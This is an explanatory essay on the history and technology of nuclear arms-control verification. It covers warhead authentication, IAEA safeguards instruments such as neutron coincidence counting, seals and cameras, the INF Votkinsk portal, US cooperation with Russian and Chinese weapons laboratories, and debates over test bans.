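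Zero-knowledge verification came from outside the weapons laboratories. Barak worked at Microsoft, and Goldston at a laboratory that studies nuclear fusion. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the weapons laboratories, held an exercise in September 2014 to explore its merits. Outsiders can develop the mathematics and test it on ordinary objects, but they would need a weapons laboratory's help to try it on a warhead. People who want confidential checks on AI models are interested in the same mathematics.

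### China's neural network

Chinese researchers have combined a zero-knowledge protocol with machine learning. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, describes a system that the China Institute of Atomic Energy published in April 2025. The researchers simulated millions of nuclear components, some with weapons-grade uranium and others with lead or less enriched uranium. They trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart by their neutron patterns.

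A polythene wall with 400 holes stands between the warhead and the detectors. It scrambles the neutron pattern to hide the warhead's shape, but lets through enough signal for the network to classify the warhead. The two sides would write and train the software together, seal it before the inspection, and repeat the measurement over several random rounds.

The article reports that the researchers have cleared one of the project's three hurdles by training and testing the network with sensitive nuclear data. They still have to convince Chinese military leaders that the network leaks no secrets, and persuade other countries to use it.

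Convincing the other countries may be harder with a neural network than with a simpler machine. The institute's researchers criticise existing information barriers because their complexity could conceal a back door, but a neural network is also complex, and people can't easily read its rules from its internal numbers. Someone who tampered with the training data might make it accept a particular kind of fake. Joint training would reduce that risk if both sides could check all the data, but the researchers say they cannot disclose some of it. High accuracy on simulated components also doesn't show how the network would perform on a real warhead altered to fool it.

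### From the laboratory to a treaty

Laboratory devices can now recognise types of warhead, confirm that plutonium meets agreed thresholds, and compare objects without recording their design. No treaty in force uses any of them to confirm that a warhead is real. New START provided for a simpler check that an object was not nuclear, but that treaty has expired.

One reason is that the United States and Russia have never agreed to a treaty that needed such devices. Their treaties have left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage. The devices are also still hard to trust. Princeton University (2020) judges that directly confirming warheads offers the highest confidence of the approaches it compares, but calls authenticating and certifying information barriers "extremely difficult".

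Some researchers therefore want to rely less on measuring warheads. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024) proposes giving each warhead a "passport" and tracking it inside a closed system, with sensors to show when warheads enter or leave. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that countries exchange coded fingerprints of their warhead records. Each country could then reveal its records gradually, but could not change them later without being detected. The fingerprints would combine American and Russian coding standards, so neither country would have to rely entirely on the other's.

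Good records can show that a container has stayed in the system since the first inspection, but they can't show that it held a real warhead then. Inspectors would still need some initial evidence, perhaps from watching the warhead being removed from a deployed missile. A United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament expects to begin work in 2027, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

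## How did laboratory equipment reach inspectors and former rivals?

No treaty has used an information barrier, but IAEA inspectors routinely use other equipment from the weapons laboratories. They have dozens of systems for measuring nuclear material without damaging it, and Los Alamos pioneered most of them, according to Summerscales (2026), in *NDA Instruments of the Safeguards Training Program*. (NDA stands for nondestructive assay, and Summerscales edits a Los Alamos journal.)

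Civilian nuclear material is easier to inspect than a warhead because the owner declares how much there is and the inspector can see the actual reading. But the quantity makes inspection difficult. The IAEA monitors 1,353 facilities, according to *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026).

### How much is missing, and since when?

Safeguards are meant to detect in time if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons (Trahan, 2020, *Safeguards and Spent Nuclear Fuel*). The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary sets that quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium. A bomb can be made with less, and the one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, but the IAEA's figure is a working estimate that allows for losses in manufacturing.

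"In time" depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA's rules assume that the country has already built its secret workshops and tested the non-nuclear components. On that assumption, inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the time the conversion would take, according to a passage of the rules reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Conversion would take days for plutonium metal and months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel.

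Measurement alone can't always show whether a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms. If a plant processes 800 kilograms a year and its instruments all read 1 percent too high or too low, its accounts could be wrong by that much even if nobody has stolen anything. A plant ten times as large would need instruments ten times as accurate to keep the error the same size. Inspectors therefore also watch the material between measurements.

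In the 1960s, inspectors didn't have suitable measuring instruments. They sent samples to a laboratory, which was slow, disrupted the plant and used up valuable material. The analysis also destroyed the sample, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, so nobody could repeat it if the plant's operator disputed the result. This matters more for verification than the other problems.

### Keepin's programme

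Robert Keepin, a Los Alamos physicist, returned in 1966 from two years as head of the IAEA's physics section in Vienna, convinced that inspectors would need instruments they could take to the nuclear material. After many briefings and budget hearings, he got funding that December for what Smith, in *The Nuclear Safeguards Program*, calls the first American research programme in safeguards. It started in a small laboratory.

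Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, told a safeguards conference in 1969 that the laboratory's work on weapons had left it with a "profound concern" that nobody should make them from stolen or diverted material. The laboratory also had a practical interest in safeguards, because it handled a lot of plutonium and had to keep track of its own stock. Its plutonium chemists gave Keepin's group real measurement problems and material to practise on, which a university would have found hard to supply.

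Industry was less interested at first. In 1970 the group put its instruments in a mobile laboratory and drove it to nuclear plants around the United States to demonstrate them. The following year, a General Electric fuel factory in North Carolina installed one for routine use. The IAEA adopted another 1971 design, the SAM-II, a battery-powered gamma-ray detector the size of a briefcase. It could find nuclear material and check uranium's enrichment, and with an added neutron counter it could also measure plutonium.

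In 1973, Los Alamos began teaching people to use the instruments. Since 1980, every new IAEA inspector has had to take a two-week course there within a year of starting. By 2023 the programme had trained about 7,000 people from more than 50 countries, including over 1,000 IAEA inspectors.

### Neutron coincidence counting

Inspectors often measure plutonium by counting neutrons, as the Russian device AVNG did. A typical gram of plutonium metal gives off 100 to 400 neutrons a second, mainly from plutonium-240 atoms that split on their own. Most gamma rays from the middle of a dense lump don't get out, but many neutrons do.

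A simple neutron count is an unreliable measure of how much plutonium is present. Plutonium also emits alpha particles, which can knock extra neutrons out of light elements such as oxygen or fluorine. Two cans with the same amount of plutonium can therefore give very different counts if one contains metal and the other a fluoride.

The extra neutrons arrive one at a time, while a splitting atom usually releases two or three at once. Neutron coincidence counting uses this difference:

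1. The inspector puts the can inside a ring of tubes filled with helium-3, a gas that produces an electrical pulse when it absorbs a neutron.
2. Each pulse makes the electronics open a short window, perhaps 50 millionths of a second long, and count any other neutrons that arrive in it. Some come from the same splitting atom and others arrive by chance.
3. The electronics open a second window of the same length much later, when any neutrons from the same atom have gone. This one catches only chance arrivals.
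4. Subtracting the second count from the first leaves the real pairs. Their rate depends on how much plutonium-240 is in the can.
5. A gamma-ray detector measures the proportions of the different isotopes, and the inspector works out the total plutonium from these.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The counter records 20,000 neutrons a second, so a window of 50 millionths of a second catches on average 20,000 × 0.00005 = 1 neutron by chance. That makes 20,000 chance pairs a second. The early windows contain 21,800 pairs a second and the late ones 20,000, so 1,800 pairs a second are real. Earlier measurements on known samples showed 18 real pairs a second for each gram of plutonium-240. The can therefore holds 100 grams of plutonium-240. If that is 10 percent of the plutonium, the total is 1 kilogram.

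Suppose the operator removes half the plutonium and hides a source of single neutrons in the can to bring the total count back up.

| | Honest can | Half the plutonium removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per second | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pairs in the early window | 21,800 | 20,900 |
| Pairs in the late window | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Real pairs | 1,800 | 900 |
| Plutonium-240 | 100 g | 50 g |
| Total plutonium | 1,000 g | 500 g |

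The theft shows up in the coincidence count but not in the plain count. An operator might still conceal it by hiding some californium-252, which also splits and releases neutrons in bursts, so the method works best alongside other evidence.

The number of real pairs is a small difference between two large numbers, so the inspector has to count long enough to reduce the random error. In this example, the error is roughly 11 percent after one second and 1 percent after 100 seconds.

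(The example is slightly simplified. Plutonium-238 and plutonium-242 also split on their own, and inspectors convert them into an equivalent amount of plutonium-240. A gram of plutonium-238 counts as 2.52 grams and a gram of plutonium-242 as 1.68.)

Los Alamos built the high-level neutron coincidence counter, which became the IAEA's standard counter and measures up to a few kilograms of plutonium. The laboratory also designed special versions. The *Plutonium Canister Counter Operations and Procedures Manual* describes one for storage canisters that typically held 4 kilograms but could hold 8, so a single canister might contain a significant quantity.

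Neutrons from one atom can split other atoms, and impurities in the container make this effect hard to calculate. Counting triples of neutrons as well as pairs gives inspectors enough information to correct for it. Uranium-235 splits on its own too rarely to measure, so inspectors have to fire neutrons into it and count the bursts that follow.

That approach didn't work well for some fresh reactor fuel. Some fuel assemblies contain rods that absorb slow neutrons, so a measurement that used slow neutrons would be right only if the inspector knew how many rods there were, and the inspector would have to trust the operator's count. In the late 1970s Los Alamos and the IAEA built a detector that fits around the assembly and has cadmium linings to filter out the slow neutrons. The remaining fast neutrons mostly pass through the rods. With the linings, a measurement takes about an hour, but the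 inspector doesn't need the operator's count.

### Seals, cameras and monitors that run alone

Once an inspector has measured a canister, a good seal lets them check on later visits that nobody has opened it, instead of measuring it again. Sandia did much of the American work on seals and surveillance, including the Cobra seal. The inspector threads a cable of many thin optical fibres through the lid and closes both ends in a small plastic body, where a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the cable comes out as a pattern of bright and dark spots. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares the photograph with the pattern on the next visit.

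The host can't replace the seal with a copy, because even the inspector couldn't make two with the same pattern. The host can see that the seal is made of plastic and glass or similar material, with nothing in it that could record or transmit. But a seal protects only the opening it closes. Somebody could cut through the back of the container without touching the seal, so inspectors have to examine the whole container too.

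Inspectors can also protect electronics they leave behind with a tamper-indicating enclosure, which, like the welded case of TRIS, shows if anybody has broken into it. Anodised aluminium is one suitable material because its coloured surface is very difficult to restore after drilling. The host can inspect the equipment before the inspector closes the case.

Cameras can record movements that a seal can't detect. In the 1980s Sandia developed a video system for the IAEA that took pictures at intervals and stored them for the next inspection. The interval depends on how long the movement that concerns the inspector would take. If it takes at least 20 minutes to lift a cask of used fuel out of a storage pool, a picture every 5 minutes will show it several times. Later digital cameras authenticate each picture, just as Sandia's seismic stations authenticate their readings, so the host can't substitute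 pictures taken when nothing was moving. The host agrees in advance to the camera's field of view, and encryption keeps outsiders from seeing the pictures.

The host can still switch off the lights, which leaves a gap in the camera's record. The gap doesn't show whether material was diverted, but the inspector may have to measure everything in the room again. An honest operator therefore has a reason to keep the lights on and avoid that nuisance.

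Radiation monitors can also run between visits. Two of them on the same passage show which way the material went, because one responds before the other. If a camera and a monitor have synchronized clocks, the inspector can skip weeks of empty pictures and look at the few minutes when something radioactive went past. Several independent devices also make cheating harder, because the host would have to defeat them all at the same moment.

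### Living beside a missile factory

The INF Treaty put this sort of equipment at the gate of a Soviet missile plant. The factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25. From July 1988 up to 30 American inspectors lived beside it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed inspectors to stay at both sites for 13 years.

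Sandia designed the American portal. Anything leaving the factory that was big enough to hold an SS-20 had to stop, and sensors and scales helped inspectors decide whether it held one. The inspectors never went into the factory, since they only needed to know what came out. Patrols around the perimeter checked that there was no other way out for a missile.

As at the missile bases, the difficulty was checking a closed SS-25 canister. The inspectors could have a few canisters opened each year, and for the rest they had CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that could show whether a missile's second stage had the dimensions of an SS-25 or an SS-20. But the X-rays could also reveal things the treaty didn't cover, and in March 1990 the factory sent missiles out before the two sides had agreed on how to use the machine. The United States protested, and the two sides soon agreed on procedures.

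Trust in the arrangement depended on more than a single device. The Soviets let the inspectors see part of a missile but kept them out of the factory. The Americans ran their own equipment and could check the X-rays when canisters were opened. They could also see when missiles left without an X-ray, as happened in 1990.

### After the Soviet Union

The equipment at Votkinsk remained American, and Americans ran it. In the 1990s the laboratories took on the more difficult job of helping Russia protect its own nuclear material.

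The Joint Verification Experiment gave American and Soviet weapons scientists their first chance to work together, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* archive. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited the two Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. In his 2026 memoir, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, he recalls a Russian nuclear complex that was badly short of money and dispirited. The American laboratories began working directly with the Russian ones, alongside the US government's wider Nunn-Lugar programme to secure former Soviet weapons.

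A common American estimate put Russia's plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside weapons at about 600 tonnes, enough for tens of thousands of bombs. The Soviet Union had relied on guards, closed cities and fear of the KGB much more than on measuring its material. This worked less well once the guards were poor and the fear had gone. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to look like ordinary processing losses. Better guards at the outer fence would have done little to stop him, but a radiation detector at the door or accounts based on good measurements might have caught him.

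The joint work supplied those things, along with stronger doors, alarms, seals and computerised records. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed it up, and the two countries finished most of the planned improvements by the end of 2008. It is difficult to say how many thefts this prevented, because Russia's economy also recovered in those years, and paying guards improves security too. But the equipment addressed a weakness that thieves had used.

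Hecker describes the Russian and American laboratories as peers. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, and the United States 1,054. The two sides worked together on basic science, including experiments that used explosives to generate very powerful electrical pulses for fusion research, and Hecker thinks this work built the trust needed for more sensitive subjects. Russian specialists also knew their own sites and security rules, and could make equipment that Russian officials would accept, as VNIIEF did with its device for checking plutonium under the Trilateral Initiative.

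By the 2010s Russia needed American money less and had less patience with American visitors at sensitive sites. The original Nunn-Lugar agreement expired in 2013. Late in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions, Russia told the Americans that it would end most of the joint security work. In 2016 it suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research. Mayhew calls the suspension a "crushing blow" to a relationship that has since almost disappeared.

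### The Chinese exchanges

Chinese and American weapons scientists had met even earlier. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with quiet ties to the Chinese weapons programme, visited Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next 16 years arranging introductions. He got Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, into the Lop Nur test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which Los Alamos wanted to interpret seismic signals from the site.

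Agnew also brought back a Chinese request for help with permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a weapon without a code. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

Safeguards were less controversial. After China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Department of Energy paid for Chinese specialists to train at its laboratories. Five had completed long visits by July 1994. Hecker says that this group, led by the physicist Sun Zuxun, laid the foundation of China's safeguards system and first applied its training at the country's two nuclear power plants.

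Hecker wanted to go further and work with the weapons scientists themselves. In October 1994 he took four colleagues to the headquarters of the Chinese weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Mianyang. Yang had advised him to come as a scientist rather than an official, because the academy's director could approve scientific contacts without asking Beijing. Hecker found that the facilities were primitive and the scientists were eager to collaborate. He didn't know that the academy was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

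On the American side, the State Department approved the exchanges in July 1994 but limited them to nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six departments and agencies oversaw them, and many in Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Civilian laboratories from both countries joined the work. In June 1998 the two countries spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials a complete system for protecting nuclear material. By then, however, Los Alamos had lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

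A spying scandal followed. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had secret information about American warheads, including the W88, which is carried on submarines. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen American designs. The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos that March, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks this outcome understated how serious Lee's security violations were.

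A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah gave a more careful account. It found that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel concluded that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It recommended keeping scientific contacts, but Congress and the administration didn't follow that advice, and China broke off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

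Attempts to restart the exchanges in 2003–06 failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, wanted it to confirm that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The charges had hurt Qian and his colleagues personally, because many Chinese people now believed that their famous weapons scientists had relied on stolen secrets.

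Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities with large radioactive sources, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes some of this reached China's weapons complex through Chinese civilian scientists, but says he doesn't know how much. According to NTI (2026), rivalry between the two countries had derailed official work on nuclear security by July 2026, when American and Chinese experts met unofficially at the centre.

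### Does safety technology need close contact?

Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that the technology itself, as well as politics, shaped this history. A country can share a simple safety device through a description or a drawing. A complex system also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but can't fully write down. To pass that on, engineers from both countries have to work side by side and trust each other, which is hard for rivals to arrange.

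Anyone can read Los Alamos's manual of more than 700 pages on its measuring techniques, but the IAEA still sends every new inspector to New Mexico to measure real plutonium with the people who know the instruments best. Coincidence counting gives wrong answers when people use it carelessly on impure material, and inspectors learn to recognise those errors partly by making them with an instructor present. China's safeguards specialists also learned during long stays at American laboratories.

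Seals and the Votkinsk portal suggest that Ding's argument applies only to technology that the other side must operate and maintain itself, such as the accounting systems in Russia. The host didn't have to learn to run the seals or the portal. The Soviets only needed assurance that the American equipment wouldn't harm them, which they could get from agreed procedures and a chance to examine it.

The Chinese case is harder for him to explain. By 1994 the personal contacts existed and the Chinese weapons scientists wanted to do more, but Washington kept the programme narrow, and then the scandal ended it. So contact may be necessary for complex technology, but it wasn't enough in China. Russia and China also differed in ways unrelated to tacit knowledge. Russia had an emergency and needed money, while the Chinese academy had no such crisis. Its former head told Hecker in 2004 that only about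 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The academy mainly wanted help with basic science, to maintain its weapons without testing them.

If, as Ding argues, people pick up unwritten knowledge by working together, they will pick up more than the parts about safety. Hecker now thinks the Chinese visitors came above all to learn how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes, and that this was worth more to them than any particular secret. He still thinks the exchanges were right, because China built a modern weapons laboratory without them and the United States lost one of its few views of it. The Chinese academy had also been working with the Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s. From what Hecker could find in Russian publications, those exchanges dealt mainly with the science behind nuclear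 weapons, and much less with keeping them safe.

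## Did the weapons laboratories help or obstruct the agreements?

The laboratories that built detectors for Project Vela and neutron counters for the INF Treaty also employed some of the most effective opponents of a test ban. A laboratory could build instruments, and it could advise the government on whether the instruments were good enough or whether the weapons would stay reliable without tests. Its leaders could also lobby for or against a treaty.

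Outsiders can test an instrument more easily than they can check advice about a secret warhead, because almost everybody who understands the warhead works for a laboratory. Physics Today (1983) pointed out that the staff who judged the reliability of existing weapons were also developing new ones. A complete test ban would have stopped much of that development. The INF and START treaties limited missiles and bombers but left the laboratories free to design and test warheads, so the charge that they obstructed agreements mainly concerns test bans.

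### Teller and the first test ban debate

On 24 June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founders of Livermore, met President Eisenhower and told him that further tests could produce a "clean" bomb with very little fallout. Two days later Eisenhower predicted one at a news conference. The *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of the bomb's designers, record that Eisenhower had also suggested sharing the technology with the Soviets. Teller asked an aide outside the Oval Office to tell the president this was a bad idea. The scientists did not persuade John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, who urged Eisenhower not to change his position on a test ban.

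That was plain lobbying, and it didn't stop the talks from opening the next year. Laboratory staff also gave more neutral advice. In 1958 Hans Bethe led a government working group on what a halt to testing would mean and how well anyone could monitor it. Its members included Harold Brown and Herbert York from Livermore, and Carson Mark and Roderick Spence from Los Alamos, and all of them agreed to its report.

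The decoupling theory, which Teller prompted RAND to study, falls somewhere between advice and lobbying. He was looking for a reason to oppose a ban, and the one he found was real but exaggerated. A government that wants to know how a treaty might fail probably needs someone like Teller to look for loopholes and someone else to estimate how big they are.

In private, the laboratory directors were less pessimistic about a halt to testing than Teller was in public. The United States stopped testing in late 1958. In March 1959 Teller, by then Livermore's director, wrote that it was too early to judge the halt's effects accurately and that his staff were exploring ways to advance weapons technology without tests. That October Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos thought some improved weapons could go into the stockpile without further testing, but complained that the Defense Department did not seem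 to share his confidence.

The two men also disagreed in public over the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Teller testified against it and Bradbury supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Kennedy administration had sought the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and continued support for the laboratories.

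Teller therefore lost the vote, but the laboratories kept most of what they needed. How much they were to blame for the failure to ban underground tests is less clear. The inflated earthquake estimates that worsened the dispute over inspections came largely from an Air Force seismologist.

### The directors and President Carter

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting to end all nuclear explosions. By the end of that year, American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a treaty text, according to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a Columbia University thesis based on declassified White House papers. The United States then scaled back the ban it was seeking.

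| Date | American position |
|---|---|
| 1977 | A ban with no end date |
| May 1978 | A five-year ban; tests for safety and reliability to resume afterwards unless other measures kept the stockpile reliable |
| July 1978 | A three-year ban, which Carter kept from the Soviets until September |
| July 1978 | No submission to the Senate before the SALT II missile treaty |

Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, later took much of the credit for changing Carter's mind. In an interview with Mulkin, *The View from San Diego*, he said he and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had met Carter for almost two hours. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, had arranged the meeting. Agnew said there was "no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around". His evidence was that they had made many enemies on the other side.

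The directors' advice influenced the proposed length of the test ban. At a White House meeting in May 1978, General David Jones of the Joint Chiefs cited their opinion that they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting, Jones then acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on a permanent ban and that nobody had yet asked them about a temporary one. Officials from the State Department and the arms control agency proposed the five-year limit largely to meet the directors' objection, since few warheads would develop serious problems in that time.

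Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes and became director of Los Alamos the next year, wanted to allow tests of three to five kilotons, but Carter had already ruled out kiloton-level tests. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* from June, Schlesinger then argued that the length of the treaty would be crucial for maintaining the laboratories' capabilities. In July Kerr accepted three years as a compromise, but in August he told a House subcommittee that the department's support also depended on tests resuming automatically when the three years ended.

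Leonard describes this as inventing new conditions, and the sequence supports him, because it looks more like a search for the least restrictive treaty than a fixed technical judgement. But Kerr and Schlesinger worked for the Energy Department, and the surviving records of those meetings contain much more of what officials said the directors thought than of what the directors themselves said.

Carter also retreated for reasons that had little to do with the laboratories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) shows that they opposed a complete ban as early as March 1977. His political advisers feared that a fight over the test ban would wreck SALT II in the Senate, and he agreed that SALT mattered more. His own policy was also inconsistent. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* recounts that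 in January 1979 he secretly offered China technical help with underground testing.

Agnew's claim is therefore too strong. The directors gave opponents an argument that few people outside the laboratories could check, and this helped shorten the treaty's duration. But the directors probably couldn't have stopped the treaty if Carter had been willing to take on the Joint Chiefs and put it ahead of SALT.

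Other people from the laboratories sided with Carter. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, became Carter's chief test ban negotiator in Geneva, a role he discusses in an oral history for UNLV. In August 1978 Bradbury, Mark and the physicist Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that stockpile reliability had depended almost entirely on methods other than nuclear tests. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a former head of a weapons laboratory as saying that the laboratories were now just "massaging details".

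### How serious was the reliability problem?

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter in June 1978 why the laboratories had not routinely tested stockpiled weapons if such tests were so critical. He added that no certified nuclear weapon had ever failed to explode.

In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, to let Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory, study whether the stockpile needed nuclear tests. Batzel agreed and gave Kidder access to the material, but also had another Livermore team write a separate report. The two reports reached opposite conclusions.

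The official team, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), reported in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* that a third of the weapon designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, or a quarter of all the designs, a nuclear test had revealed the problem. The problems came from ageing, safety concerns, environmental effects and gaps in the designers' understanding.

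Two warheads, the W68 and W84, had produced lower yields than their designers predicted, and nobody could explain why. The W68 was a remanufactured weapon, which mattered because critics of testing wanted to replace ageing warheads with new copies. Miller and colleagues thought exact copies were impossible because suppliers close, materials change, and factory workers learn techniques that never get written into the specifications.

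Kidder disagreed. He thought most of the trouble came from designs that had entered the stockpile without enough testing, so it was weak evidence about the mature weapons that remained. He considered those weapons robust enough that inspection and careful remanufacture would keep them reliable. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because nobody can afford to test it in every possible condition.

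Some of this dispute was about what counts as a failure. A warhead that yields less than predicted may still destroy a city but fail to destroy a hardened missile silo. The official report also conceded that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, and that experienced staff could probably cope without testing in the short term. But the authors feared that the staff's judgement would start to fade within three to five years, as they believed it had during the moratorium of 1958–61.

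The fear seems to have been sincere. The designers cited specific cases, and those who had been surprised by their own warheads had good reason to be cautious. The fear also supported the work they wanted to keep doing. Since then the United States has gone more than three decades without a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories have continued to judge the stockpile reliable. That counts against the firm "no" they gave in 1987 when asked whether it could last in the longer term. It doesn't fully vindicate Kidder, because the programme that replaced testing was far bigger than inspection and remanufacture.

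### Uncertainty as an argument

Kincade observed in *Banning nuclear tests* that by 1978 the argument in Washington had moved from verification to reliability. It moved back to verification under President Reagan, whose officials said they could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough, although the Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same uncertainty factor of 2.

van der Vink and Paine argue that officials misrepresented this uncertainty to protect testing. One of their examples is Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who had worked at Livermore. He told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300 or as small as 75. That makes 300 sound like an ordinary result. If the Soviets had really exploded 300 kilotons, the chance of an estimate of 150 or less would have been only about 1 in 40.

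Smaller violations were easier to hide. With the same uncertainty, and with the regional bias already corrected, a 200-kiloton test has about a 1 in 5 chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less. The chance that the estimates for two such tests both fall within the limit is about 1 in 23, and for three it is less than 1 in 100. A country that cheated might do somewhat better in practice, because analysts expected estimates for some legal tests to be slightly above the limit, but it couldn't plan a weapons programme that depended on repeated violations going undetected.

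There was a reasonable case for stricter verification. Barker argued that Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would now be more useful to their designers. The Americans also hadn't calibrated their formula at the Soviet test site. An administration that worried about this should have wanted more seismic data from inside the Soviet Union.

In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea while criticising seismologists for having no hard data. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX measurements would serve "no practical purpose". It also complained that the data were inadequate to support the accuracy claimed for seismic methods.

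Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that people in government who wanted to slow the move to a test ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues". His account comes close to confirming that delay was a motive for pursuing the method. CORRTEX couldn't detect secret tests, so the time spent on it was taken from work on monitoring a complete ban.

van der Vink and Paine conclude that the policy process had a built-in conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the treaties were verifiable opposed further limits on testing. They weren't neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and van der Vink for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

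Most of their evidence concerns the White House, the Pentagon and the arms control agency. Livermore's testimony had undercut the administration's accusations of Soviet noncompliance. The laboratories lobbied for continued testing, which gave officials a reason to delay, but the misleading statistics came mainly from the officials.

### A private seismic project

Thomas Cochran of the NRDC thought the American and Soviet governments were using verification as an excuse, and wanted to "call the bluff of both parties". In May 1986 he proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that scientists from each country monitor the other's test sites. The Academy agreed within a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. The Soviet Union was nine months into a moratorium on testing and wanted the United States to join.

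The scientists set up three temporary stations around the Semipalatinsk test site that year. In spring 1987 they installed better seismometers about 120 miles from the site. Private grants and donations covered the full cost of the American side, $2.4 million a year. The staff came from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and other university groups.

The Soviet Union had resumed testing in February 1987, but its military would not let the visitors record weapons tests, so the visitors mostly recorded earthquakes and blasts from mines and quarries. To get controlled signals, they set off three large chemical explosions in September 1987. According to Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, the aims were to find out how sensitive the stations were, how far high-frequency waves travelled, and how chemical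 explosions differed from nuclear ones and earthquakes.

The most interesting result was that the team could measure high-frequency waves at least 400 miles away through Kazakhstan's old, hard rock. These waves usually fade quickly, so seismologists had long relied on slower ones, which travel further. John Adams, who ran the NRDC, compared this to identifying a tune from the bass notes coming through a neighbour's wall. High-frequency waves add detail that may help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

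The American half of the project started more slowly. That autumn a crew lowered a seismometer down a 314-foot hole at Deep Springs, California, and planned two more stations in Nevada, at Ely and Nelson. The instrument took 250 readings a second and sent them by satellite to Scripps. No Soviet scientists came. The US government would grant them visas only if they also visited the Nevada Test Site to see the administration's preferred verification method, and the Soviet government refused.

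The State Department relented the following spring. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* reported that Soviet Academy scientists could do fieldwork in Nevada for the first time. A delegation of 15 brought its own instruments for three chemical explosions on 29 and 30 April 1988, each equivalent to 10 or 15 tons of TNT. For one explosion, the crew fired a ton of explosive in each of ten holes in the Black Rock Desert.

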